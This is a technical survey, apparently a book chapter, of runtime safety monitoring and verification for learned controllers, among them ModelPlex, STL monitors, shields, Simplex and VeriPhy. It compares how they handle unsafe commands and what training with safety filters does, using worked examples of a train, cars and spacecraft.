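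The optimistic shield assumes the safest behaviour in the branches the agent did not take, so it allows the disastrous action in both rooms and can't enforce the limit. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst behaviour there, so it blocks the action in both rooms. In the experiments, the pessimistic shield was no more permissive than a shield that tolerates no avoidable risk. A compromise shield allows the action in room 1 and blocks it in room 2. It is safe and can't allow any more agents without becoming unsafe, but the choice of room is arbitrary.

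Heck and colleagues also build such shields gradually, adding choices that agents have proposed in earlier runs as long as the total risk stays within the limit. The shield must not change during a run. If it did, it would allow the disastrous action in whichever room the coin had selected, and every run would end in disaster.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds to each state the probability of failure that the agent is still allowed. Each time the agent chooses an action, it also chooses how to divide this allowance among the possible next states. In the coin example, it would have to decide before the toss which room gets the allowance. Any strategy that depends only on the current state and its allowance then keeps the probability of failure over the whole run within the limit.

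### Motion between measurements

The model monitor compares measurements taken at most T seconds apart. If the real motion between them follows the model, the proof also covers every moment in between, because a differential equation in dL may stop after any length of time up to T. The measurements alone can't show that the motion followed the model. If a water tank's level is 0.9 at two successive readings and the commanded flow was zero, the monitor's check passes, although a surge could have lifted the level above 1 and drained away between the readings. The prediction monitor assumes a bound on such deviations, so its theorem covers the whole cycle.

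An STL monitor has the same problem with sampled signals. Suppose the train must not exceed 10 m/s, can change its speed by at most 2 m/s each second, and has its speed measured once a second. If two consecutive readings are 9.5 m/s, the train could have accelerated to 10.5 m/s and braked again between them. The speed between two readings can exceed their average by at most 1 m/s, so if every reading is at most 9 m/s, the train kept to the limit throughout.

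A shield's guarantee depends on its finite model, which can miss a collision between two steps. If a drone moves 10 m per step and a wall is 2 m thick, the cells before and after the step can both be free of walls even though the drone flies through one. The model must mark such a step as a collision. A Simplex decision module likewise has to check the whole path of the next cycle, not only its end point.

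### Deadlines and goals

All four methods can handle requirements about states, such as x ≤ e. They differ more on deadlines. STL expresses a deadline in one line, shields and some Simplex designs track it with an automaton, and a dL model needs an extra clock and a new proof.

None of the four methods guarantees by itself that the train eventually reaches the station. An STL monitor can at most confirm that the train has arrived.

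A shield can help an agent reach a goal by keeping the goal reachable. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a drone that must not drain its battery before it reaches its destination. The shield blocks actions that would make arrival impossible, but whether the drone arrives depends on the agent. The drone will eventually arrive if, for example, the agent keeps trying random actions from time to time.

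### Maximally permissive relative to what

Kabra and colleagues define the best control envelope as the safe one with the largest invariant and, among safe envelopes with that invariant, the most permissive guards.

The best envelope depends on the actions in the model, the differential equations and T. If the train's controller decided every 0.5 seconds instead of every second, the best guard would allow acceleration at 10 m/s up to 64.5 m instead of 53 m. Adding an emergency brake of 2.5 m/s² to the actions would let a train at 10 m/s wait until 80 m to brake, instead of 75 m. An envelope that omits coasting is still optimal by this definition, even though coasting is safe in many states.

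A shield that tolerates no risk is maximally permissive relative to its finite model, even if a coarse grid makes it block actions that are safe in the real system. The coin example shows that this doesn't hold in general for shields that limit total risk. Simplex is as permissive as its baseline allows, provided the decision module checks commands against the exact recoverable region. For the train with two commands and a fine enough model, the three methods agree. STL monitoring by itself blocks nothing, so permissiveness doesn't apply to it.

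### What engineers still have to trust

These theorems protect a train only if the onboard program computes the formulas in them. The proofs in KeYmaera X depend on a small core that checks each step, not on the much larger search software. A shield depends on the program that solves the game, unless somebody checks the result separately. This simple check confirms that every state in the winning region has at least one allowed action and that every allowed action leads back into the region. Simplex depends on the calculation of the recoverable region and on the code for the decision module and the baseline. An STL monitor depends on its own code and on whoever wrote the formula. All four also depend on the sensors and the compiler.

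Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, extend the proof to the machine code. Starting from a verified dL model, VeriPhy produces a program called a sandbox, which runs the untrusted controller, checks each command, substitutes the fallback if the check fails, and compares the next measurement with the model. It works in three steps:

1. KeYmaera X proves that every run of the sandbox is safe. The comparison with the model is a test in the dL sense, so the theorem does not cover runs in which it fails.
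2. Isabelle/HOL, another theorem prover, supplies a proof that evaluating the formulas with intervals of 32-bit whole numbers is sound. If rounding left the train's predicted stopping point somewhere between 99.9 and 100.1 m, the comparison with 100 m would be "unknown", and the sandbox would brake.
3. CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has itself been proved correct, turns the sandbox into machine code.

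A verified checker also rechecks the KeYmaera X proofs, which run to about 200,000 steps, so an error in KeYmaera X alone would not let a false proof through. Rechecking took 6.5 seconds for a robot that must not hit obstacles in a corridor. The guarantee still depends on the cores of the other two provers (about 12,000 lines of code), a hand-written parser, the software that solves arithmetic problems, and the separation between the untrusted controller's memory and the sandbox's. The code connecting the sandbox to the sensors and motors must also be correct. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, by Bohrer and colleagues, reports tests in a simulator and on a ground robot controlled by a Raspberry Pi.

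The table compares the four methods, assuming that the plant behaves as each one requires:

| | ModelPlex | STL monitoring | Shields | Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | The state is safe now, and an approved command keeps the invariant | The verdict on the recorded signal is correct | No violation, or a limited risk per decision | The baseline can still keep the plant safe |
| Time horizon | Unlimited, as long as the checks continue | The recorded part of the run | Unlimited; h steps for a limited risk | Unlimited, if the baseline takes over in the recoverable region |
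| Motion between measurements | Covered if it follows the model, or stays within the prediction monitor's bound | Needs a bound on how fast the signal changes | Covered if the finite model includes it | Covered if the decision module checks the whole cycle |
| Deadlines | With a clock in the model | Yes | Yes | In some designs |
| Reaching a goal | No | Can confirm it but not enforce it | Only with assumptions about the agent | No |
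| Maximally permissive relative to | The listed actions, equations and T, if the envelope is optimal | Does not apply | The finite model, if it tolerates no risk | One baseline |
| Trusted besides sensors and compiler | Prover core, arithmetic solver | Formula, monitor code | Game solver, shield code | Region calculation, decision module, baseline code |

### Checking a learned certificate while the machine runs

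Most of these guarantees depend on a proof or calculation that engineers finish before the machine starts. That can take too long when the safety argument relies on a neural network. For example, some researchers train a network to act as a barrier function, which assigns a number to every state. The number must be at least zero in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state, and the controller must never let it fall below zero. For the train, b = 100 − x − v²/4 is a barrier function if the controller respects the guard on acceleration.

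The usual way to keep b from falling below zero is to limit how fast it may fall, for example to a rate no greater than b. Accelerating from 10 m/s makes b fall at 20 m/s at first. At 55 m, b is 20 m, so a check made only at that moment would approve acceleration, but b would be −2 m after a full cycle. The condition therefore has to hold throughout the cycle, not just when the controller decides.

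Verifying a barrier network for every state takes a lot of computation. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) reports tests in which a verification program needed 50 seconds for a network with two layers of 8 neurons and 253 seconds for one with four such layers. With eight layers of 16 neurons, it had not produced an answer after two hours.

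At each step, their monitor calculates a region that contains every state the machine could reach within the lookahead time, given the limits on the control inputs. If the region contains no unsafe state, the check is finished. Otherwise the monitor examines the part of the boundary b = 0 that lies inside the region. The networks use ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. On each piece of the state space where the same neurons are active, the network is a linear function, so the monitor can check the barrier conditions there by solving linear inequalities. It starts from one piece and works outwards to those that differ only in whether one neuron is active.

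Henzinger and colleagues prove that a positive verdict means the barrier conditions hold until a chosen time h from now, provided that the region contains the true motion, the verifier is correct and each check finishes before the next observation. The monitor has to look two observation intervals further ahead than h, because each verdict arrives up to one interval late and must remain valid until the next verdict arrives.

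Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated satellite approaching another, with 323 random starting states. For the eight-layer network that the verification program could not handle, the monitor found violations in 5 runs when looking 4 seconds ahead and in 164 when looking 20 seconds ahead. Checks took less than 16 milliseconds on average, and the satellite's controller acts every 100 milliseconds. But the theorem requires every check to finish in time, so the average is not enough to establish the guarantee. The monitor has more pieces to check near the boundary, and they warn that the fallback may not always react in time there. For a train at 10 m/s, the look-ahead time h would have to be at least 5 seconds, the time it takes to stop.

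This monitor needs a model of the plant. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that needs no model and looks for statistical evidence that the certificate is wrong. Its certificate B uses the opposite sign, so higher values mean more danger. B must be at least 1 in every unsafe state, and its expected value must never rise from one step to the next. If both conditions hold and B starts at 0.1, the plant stays safe forever with a probability of at least 90%.

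The monitor keeps a running value that starts at 1. At each step it multiplies this value by 1 + λ × (change in B), where λ sets how strongly the value responds to changes in B. It raises an alarm if the value reaches 20. If the certificate is right, B is not expected to rise at any step, and the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%. This limit covers the whole run, unlike the probability for a conformal STL monitor.

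However, this guarantee limits false alarms, not missed ones. Suppose B never falls by more than 0.2 in one step, so that λ = 5 can't make the stake negative. If B rises from 0.1 by 0.05 per step, the stake grows by a factor of 1.25 each step, and the alarm comes after 14 steps, when B is 0.8. If B instead jumps from 0.1 to 0.55 and then to 1, the stake has reached only 10.6, and there has been no alarm even though the machine may already be in an unsafe state.

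## Vetting the outputs of a neural controller

Since nobody can read a neural network's reasons from its parameters, a check has to evaluate the output alone. Many networks compute a score or probability for every available command, so if the top-ranked command is unsafe, the others are already ranked as alternatives. Other networks output a number from a continuous range, which a check can correct slightly instead of discarding. During training, the network also changes continually, and how rejected commands are handled affects what it learns.

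### Replacing, masking and projecting

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts 47 earlier works by how they handle unsafe commands. Replacement substitutes a fixed fallback or a random safe command for the unsafe one. Projection substitutes the closest safe command. Masking removes unsafe commands before the network chooses.

Suppose the train's network assigns probabilities of 60% to acceleration, 30% to gentle braking at 1 m/s² and 10% to full braking. At 60 m and 10 m/s, only acceleration is unsafe. Replacing it with the fallback applies full braking. Masking sets the probability of acceleration to zero and scales the other two up to 75% and 25%, which makes gentle braking the most likely command. Both methods keep the train safe, but masking also keeps the relative probabilities the network gave to the safe commands.

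If the network can output any acceleration u between −2 and 2 m/s², the guard determines the safe range. At 60 m and 10 m/s it requires

60 + 10 + u/2 + (10 + u)²/4 ≤ 100,

which holds for u up to 0.87. If the network requests 2 m/s², the options are:

| Intervention | Command sent | State after 1 s | Stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace with the fallback | −2 | 69 m, 8 m/s | 85 m |
| Replace with a random safe command | between −2 and 0.87 | varies | 85 to 100 m |
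| Project to the nearest safe command | 0.87 | 70.4 m, 10.9 m/s | 100 m |

Projection changes the request least but uses up the whole margin, so one second later full braking is the only safe command left. Likewise, in experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, a few unsafe proposals in a row quickly left projection with very few safe commands.

Masking a continuous range is harder because there is no list of actions to cross off. Krasowski and colleagues rescale the network's whole output range to fit the safe one. For the train, rescaling would turn a request for 2 into 0.87, but it would also turn a request for 0, which is already safe, into −0.56. Their version requires both ranges to have the same midpoint, so at 60 m it could use only −0.87 to 0.87. Once only full braking was safe, it would have no command left.

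The four methods lend themselves to different interventions:

| Method | What it computes | Suitable intervention |
|---|---|---|
| ModelPlex controller monitor | Yes or no for one state and command | Masking if there are few commands, otherwise the fallback; projection if the guard can be solved for the command |
| STL monitor | A verdict or a margin for a signal | None without a separate fallback |
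| Shield | The list of allowed actions | Masking (pre-shield) or replacement (post-shield) |
| Simplex | Whether the baseline could still take over | Replacement with the baseline's command |

For the train, solving the guard means solving one quadratic equation. Feng and colleagues derive monitors for two versions of the train, one with a continuous command and one that can only brake or accelerate. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, a 2026 paper on shields computed from data, also suggests treating these cases differently. If there are a few separate actions, the shield takes the safe one the learner values most, and if the range is continuous, it projects the learner's action onto the safe set.

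An STL margin can also serve as a reward during training. Krasowski and colleagues class this as a soft constraint because it discourages unsafe behaviour but does not rule it out.

### Which intervention works best

Krasowski and colleagues also ran the first benchmark of all three interventions. They trained agents to balance a pendulum and to stabilise a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, using five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. Every intervention used the same verified set of safe states. None of the protected agents violated a constraint, while the unprotected agents kept violating constraints even after their performance had levelled off.

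On the quadrotor, the harder task, replacing unsafe commands with random safe ones earned the highest reward on average, and the check stepped in less often than with projection. Projection also needed a fallback, because small rounding errors sometimes left its optimisation program without a solution. This ranking comes from two small stabilisation tasks and does not always hold. In the earlier comparison of shields on five systems, pre-shielding, which is masking, beat replacement.

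A penalty for each intervention improved training for both replacement and projection. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* why projection in particular needs one. At 60 m, requests for 0.9 and 2 m/s² both become 0.87, so the train moves identically and the network receives the same reward, even though 0.9 was nearly right. They call this action aliasing. A penalty proportional to the size of the correction distinguishes the two requests, because it is larger for 2 than for 0.9.

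Their main question is where to put the projection. It can be part of the environment, so that the network learns only from its effects, or it can be the last layer of the network, so that the training algorithm computes how each parameter affects the corrected command. Aliasing harms the second arrangement more, because above 0.87 the corrected command doesn't change with the request, and the calculated influence of the parameters is exactly zero. With a suitable penalty, the built-in projection matched or beat the external one in a range of environments. The poor result for plain projection in 2022 may therefore be due as much to how the agents learned as to projection itself.

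### Justified Speculative Control

Masking with a proved monitor is older than that benchmark. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), combined reinforcement learning with both ModelPlex monitors and called the result Justified Speculative Control. Before each decision:

1. The model monitor compares the previous state, the last command and the current state.
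2. If the change fits the model, the controller monitor tests every available action, and the agent chooses among those that pass. A trained network takes the one it ranks highest.
3. If the change doesn't fit the model, the agent may choose any action.

If the plant always behaves as modelled, every state the agent reaches is provably safe, whatever learning algorithm it uses and however little it has learned. The last step is speculative. Once the plant has departed from the model, the proof no longer distinguishes safe actions from unsafe ones, and the list of permitted actions might even exclude the one that would help.

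The method was tested on adaptive cruise control, where a car must follow another without hitting or losing it. After 100,000 training steps, each learned strategy was run from 12,848 starting states. In half the tests, the simulator shifted the distance between the cars by two units in 5% of steps, a disturbance the model did not allow for.

| Simulator | Agent | Crashes | Falls behind | Follows steadily |
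|---|---|---|---|---|
| As modelled | With monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| As modelled | Without | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| With disturbances | With monitors | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| With disturbances | Without | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The monitors prevented the crashes, but the agent still followed properly from fewer than 4% of the starting states. The learning algorithm was deliberately simple, so this result is weak evidence of how a better learner would do under the same monitors.

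Crashes rose as disturbances became more frequent, reaching 41 at a disturbance rate of 50%. A variant that rewards the agent for returning to states the model covers reduced this to 34.

Lifting all restrictions when the model monitor fails is a questionable default. On the slope from the earlier example, the train's monitor fails after one second of braking, and the speculative rule would then let the network accelerate towards the end of the track. Full braking is still the best available action, even though the proof no longer covers it. Letting the network choose freely makes more sense where the fallback could do harm, as hard braking can on ice.

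### Verifying the network with the same formula

A runtime check evaluates the controller monitor for one state at a time. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, use the same formula to check a finished network in all relevant states before deployment. Their method, VerSAILLE, turns the formula into a search for a state that satisfies the invariant but in which the network's command fails the monitor. For a network that always accelerates the train, 60 m and 10 m/s is such a state.

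If no such state exists, the network can replace the control envelope in the dL model, and the proof of safety for unlimited time still holds. The argument represents the network as a hybrid program. From any state in the invariant, this program issues only commands the envelope allows, so every run of the system with the network is also a run of the system already proved safe. The search can ignore states outside the invariant because the system never reaches them.

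Existing programs for verifying neural networks accept only linear conditions, but a stopping distance depends on the square of the speed, v². The tool NCubeV encloses each curve between straight segments, divides the inputs into pieces and passes each piece to such a program. A reported violation may result from the approximation alone. NCubeV therefore also examines the region around the violation where the network is linear. There, an exact arithmetic solver can check whether the violation is real without reasoning about the whole network.

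Teuber and colleagues applied this to eight networks that advise pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. Each network has 270 neurons and covers the case where a particular piece of advice was given last. For an intruder in level flight, and leaving aside the advice "clear of conflict", NCubeV proved two networks safe in about 20 minutes each. The other six were unsafe. NCubeV took 3.7 to 5.5 hours per network to list all the unsafe regions, which numbered between 5,259 and 49,428, but it found the first within 1.4 hours in every case. In one region, the network advises the pilot to climb and then to descend, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later. A less complete search with climbing or descending intruders found failures even in the two networks proved safe for level flight.

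### A neural driver on a highway

In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) tried all three uses of the formula (monitoring with a fallback, Justified Speculative Control and verification in advance) on one case study for the ABZ 2025 conference, in which a neural network drives a car on a simulated highway. They considered a single straight lane.

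The dL model has two cars of length L with speeds between 0 and V. The other car may accelerate or brake at any time, up to its physical limits. The network's car decides at least every T seconds, and its brakes guarantee only a minimum deceleration, which may be less than the other car's maximum. The network's car is safe behind the other if it would still stop at least L behind it when the other car brakes as hard as possible and the network's car brakes only at its guaranteed rate. For example, suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, the front car can brake at 5 m/s², and the network's car behind it is guaranteed 4 m/s². The front car needs 40 m to stop and the network's car needs 50 m, so their positions must be at least L + 10 m apart.

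The guard on a requested acceleration has three cases:

- If the car brakes at least as hard as guaranteed, the condition above is enough.
- If it brakes more gently but would stop before the next decision, the guard uses the stopping distance for that gentle braking. The copied guard for the train lacked this case.
- Otherwise, the guard adds up the distance covered during a full cycle and the distance needed to stop afterwards.

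The proof for a car in front of the other uses speeds relative to the speed limit V, which makes the problem a mirror image of the first. KeYmaera X checked both proofs, which have roughly 21,000 and 26,000 steps.

The envelope chooses an acceleration, but the network outputs three numbers, for "brake", "idle" and "accelerate", and the surrounding software carries out the command with the largest. Prebet and colleagues therefore wrote a second controller model that picks three arbitrary numbers, derives the acceleration from them and applies the same guard. They then proved that the new model refines the old one, meaning that, apart from the three extra numbers, the old model can produce every change of state that the new one can. Since every run of the old model is safe, so is every run of the new one, and they did not have to repeat the original proof.

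ModelPlex turned the new model into a monitor. The raw formula includes quantities that the network doesn't receive, such as the clock, so Prebet and colleagues derived a shorter version in terms of the two cars' positions and speeds and the three outputs. They proved the two formulas equivalent, as long as the surrounding software handles the acceleration and the clock correctly.

### A simulator that did not match its specification

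The first obstacle was that "brake" meant different things in the specification and in the agents supplied with the case study. In the specification, braking always slows a moving car, but in the agents each command raised or lowered a target speed by 5 m/s. If a car was driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, the command "brake" lowered the target to 15 m/s, so the car accelerated. No proof about the specification applied to these agents, so Prebet and colleagues trained a new network whose commands set the acceleration directly.

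NCubeV then took 3.6 hours to list 14,917 regions in which the new network could choose an unsafe command, with an example state for each. Simulations started from these states produced 538 crashes in the simulator's ordinary traffic. Braking would have avoided all of them. When the car in front made an emergency stop, there were 3,593 crashes.

They traced the failure to the training conditions. The simulated drivers rarely brake hard, so the network had seldom had to react to an emergency stop. The brakes of the vehicle it controlled always worked at full strength, although the specification allows weaker ones, and training appeared to start from only a small part of the permitted situations.

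A second, smaller network, with two layers of 16 neurons, was trained to address this. At least 80% of its training runs began in states that satisfied the invariant, and in each control cycle there was a 15% chance that a car would begin an emergency stop. The network never crashed in 1,000 test drives behind a braking car, but NCubeV still found 11,059 unsafe regions in 1.9 hours.

| Network | Verification time | Unsafe regions | Crashes in ordinary traffic | Crashes behind a braking car |
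|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.6 h | 14,917 | 538 | 3,593 |
| Second | 1.9 h | 11,059 | 4,852 | 8,713 |

The second network's higher crash counts don't mean that it drives worse. The simulations started from states that NCubeV had selected because the network fails there, so they don't measure how often a crash would happen on the road. The two networks were also verified against different requirements, with up to five cars for the second and two for the first.

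The simulator, not the network, caused a few of the crashes. In 181 of the simulations in ordinary traffic and 40 of those behind a braking car, the car crashed even if it braked fully from the start, which the dL proof rules out. The simulator moves the cars in small time steps and simplifies their motion within each step. For example, if a program moves the train through each one-second step at the speed it had when the step began, a train braking from 10 m/s covers 10 + 8 + 6 + 4 + 2 = 30 m, when it should cover 25. With steps of 0.1 seconds, it covers 25.5 m. When Prebet and colleagues used finer steps, the spurious crashes disappeared, and nearly all those the network had caused remained.

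### The same network with a runtime check

They also ran the first network with two runtime checks, in 1,000 simulated drives that began in states satisfying the invariant. One followed VeriPhy's design and replaced an unsafe command with braking, although it was a Python version without VeriPhy's guarantees about the compiled code. The other was Justified Speculative Control. Behind a car making an emergency stop, with only the guaranteed braking available, the results were:

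| Controller | Average reward | Drives with a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 5.44 | 99.6% |
| With braking as replacement | 16.47 | 0% |
| With Justified Speculative Control | 16.47 | 0% |

The speculative version chose "idle" in 6.3% of time steps, and the version that used braking as the replacement never did. Keeping the network's ranking changed how the car drove but did not increase the reward when the car was behind a braking car.

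Prebet and colleagues had to change Justified Speculative Control because the simulator's cars often did not move as the differential equations predict. The usual model monitor would therefore have failed and lifted the protection in most states. They replaced it with a weaker test of whether the current state satisfies the invariant. Even this test needed wider speed limits, because the simulator sometimes produced speeds below 0 or above V.

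The weaker test can detect that the plant has departed from the model only if the car also leaves the invariant. Fulton and Platzer's theorem requires a plant that moves as modelled, and this simulator did not, so the absence of crashes is good experimental evidence but does not follow from the theorem. A stricter model monitor with a tolerance for the simulator's errors would have kept more of the guarantee, but it would have required deciding how large those errors can be.

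### Before deployment or at every decision

Verification before deployment is most useful where there is no fallback action that is always safe. The train can brake, but an aircraft can't stop in the air, and replacing advice to climb with advice to descend may cause a collision. A verified network also needs no controller monitor on board, and nothing interferes with its commands. Verification can also find failures that tests miss, as it did for the second highway network, which had completed a thousand test drives without a failure.

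But verification only helps if the network passes, and neither highway network did. The runtime check made the first one usable without changing it. Verification also has to be repeated whenever the network changes. In the worst case, the time it takes can double with each added neuron, and the largest network Teuber and colleagues had verified by 2024 had 270 neurons. Even a verified network is only safe on a plant that follows the model, so a model monitor is still worth having.

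The amount of computation a runtime check needs depends on the intervention. Replacing a command with a fallback takes one evaluation of the monitor, while masking takes one for each available command. The 2016 monitor for cruise control has 78 operators, so testing three commands takes about 234 operations, close to the 256 multiplications between the two layers of the small highway network. A shield only looks up the current state in a stored table. The computation in a Simplex system depends on how far ahead the decision module calculates.

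*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that correcting a command often takes less computation than masking, because it needs only one safe command. Projection must also find the safe command closest to the original. If the safety conditions are linear in the command, this is a standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly, but a hard deadline still requires a limit on the search. The robots in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) search for the nearest command that passes for a fixed number of steps, and a learned fallback takes over if they find none.

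### Training with a check and removing it later

Suppose a network controlling the train is rewarded for the distance the train covers before stopping, and is trained with a check that replaces unsafe commands. A network that always requests acceleration then does almost perfectly, because the check stops the train at 99 m. Without the check, the same network drives the train off the end of the track.

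Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, measured how often this happens. They trained 880 agents with and without runtime checks on a pendulum and on two versions of a task in which one spacecraft docks with another without approaching too fast. They then tested each agent with the check on and off. The table gives the success rates for one learning algorithm, with a Simplex check that simulates the backup controller before accepting a command:

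| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with the check | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Agents trained in the same way but with different random seeds differed in whether they came to depend on the check. A penalty made dependence less likely but didn't always prevent it, and in two dimensions it also lowered the success rate with the check on. Across all the experiments, agents meant to operate without a check did best when they also trained without one and received a penalty for each violation. That is acceptable in a simulator, where a crash does no harm. If training has to be safe, Hamilton and colleagues recommend using a check with a penalty for each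 intervention.

Agents also learned better with a Simplex switch than with a filter that makes the smallest possible correction. Hamilton and colleagues think this is because the switch intervenes only at the last moment, which lets the agent explore more.

A network's dependence on the check is harmless if the check stays in place. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the check also doesn't reduce final performance, provided that it blocks a command only when that command would take the system out of the largest possible safe set. Such a check never changes a safe command, so the best safe strategy works as well with the check as without it. Any network combined with the check is itself a safe strategy, so it can't do better than the best one. Training an agent with the check therefore has the same optimum as training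 it to be both safe and capable. In experiments on simulated robots, agents trained with the check never violated a constraint, and their final performance matched or exceeded that of unfiltered agents.

The theorem covers the performance an agent eventually reaches, but not how quickly it gets there. It also doesn't cover overly cautious checks. A shield on a coarse grid might block a command that the best strategy needs, and no amount of training would make up for it.

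More recent experiments also show that a check can help training. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents crossed a grid world with lava. The masked agents earned high rewards early, while the unshielded one reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into unsafe states throughout training. *Learning When to Act* (2026) tested a network that chooses both its command and the time until its next decision, with and without a check. A reward for staying stable did not replace the check. Agents trained with the check made 1.27 to 1.84 times fewer decisions per run, because they could safely try longer intervals.

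*Turning Safety into Competence* treats using the same filter in training and operation as critical, because its robots learn to choose tactics that the filter rarely overrides. Changing the filter after training can therefore cause problems. If engineers find that a train's brakes are weaker than they assumed and tighten the filter, the train stays safe, but its network learned to work within the old limits, so the filter will override it more often until someone retrains it.
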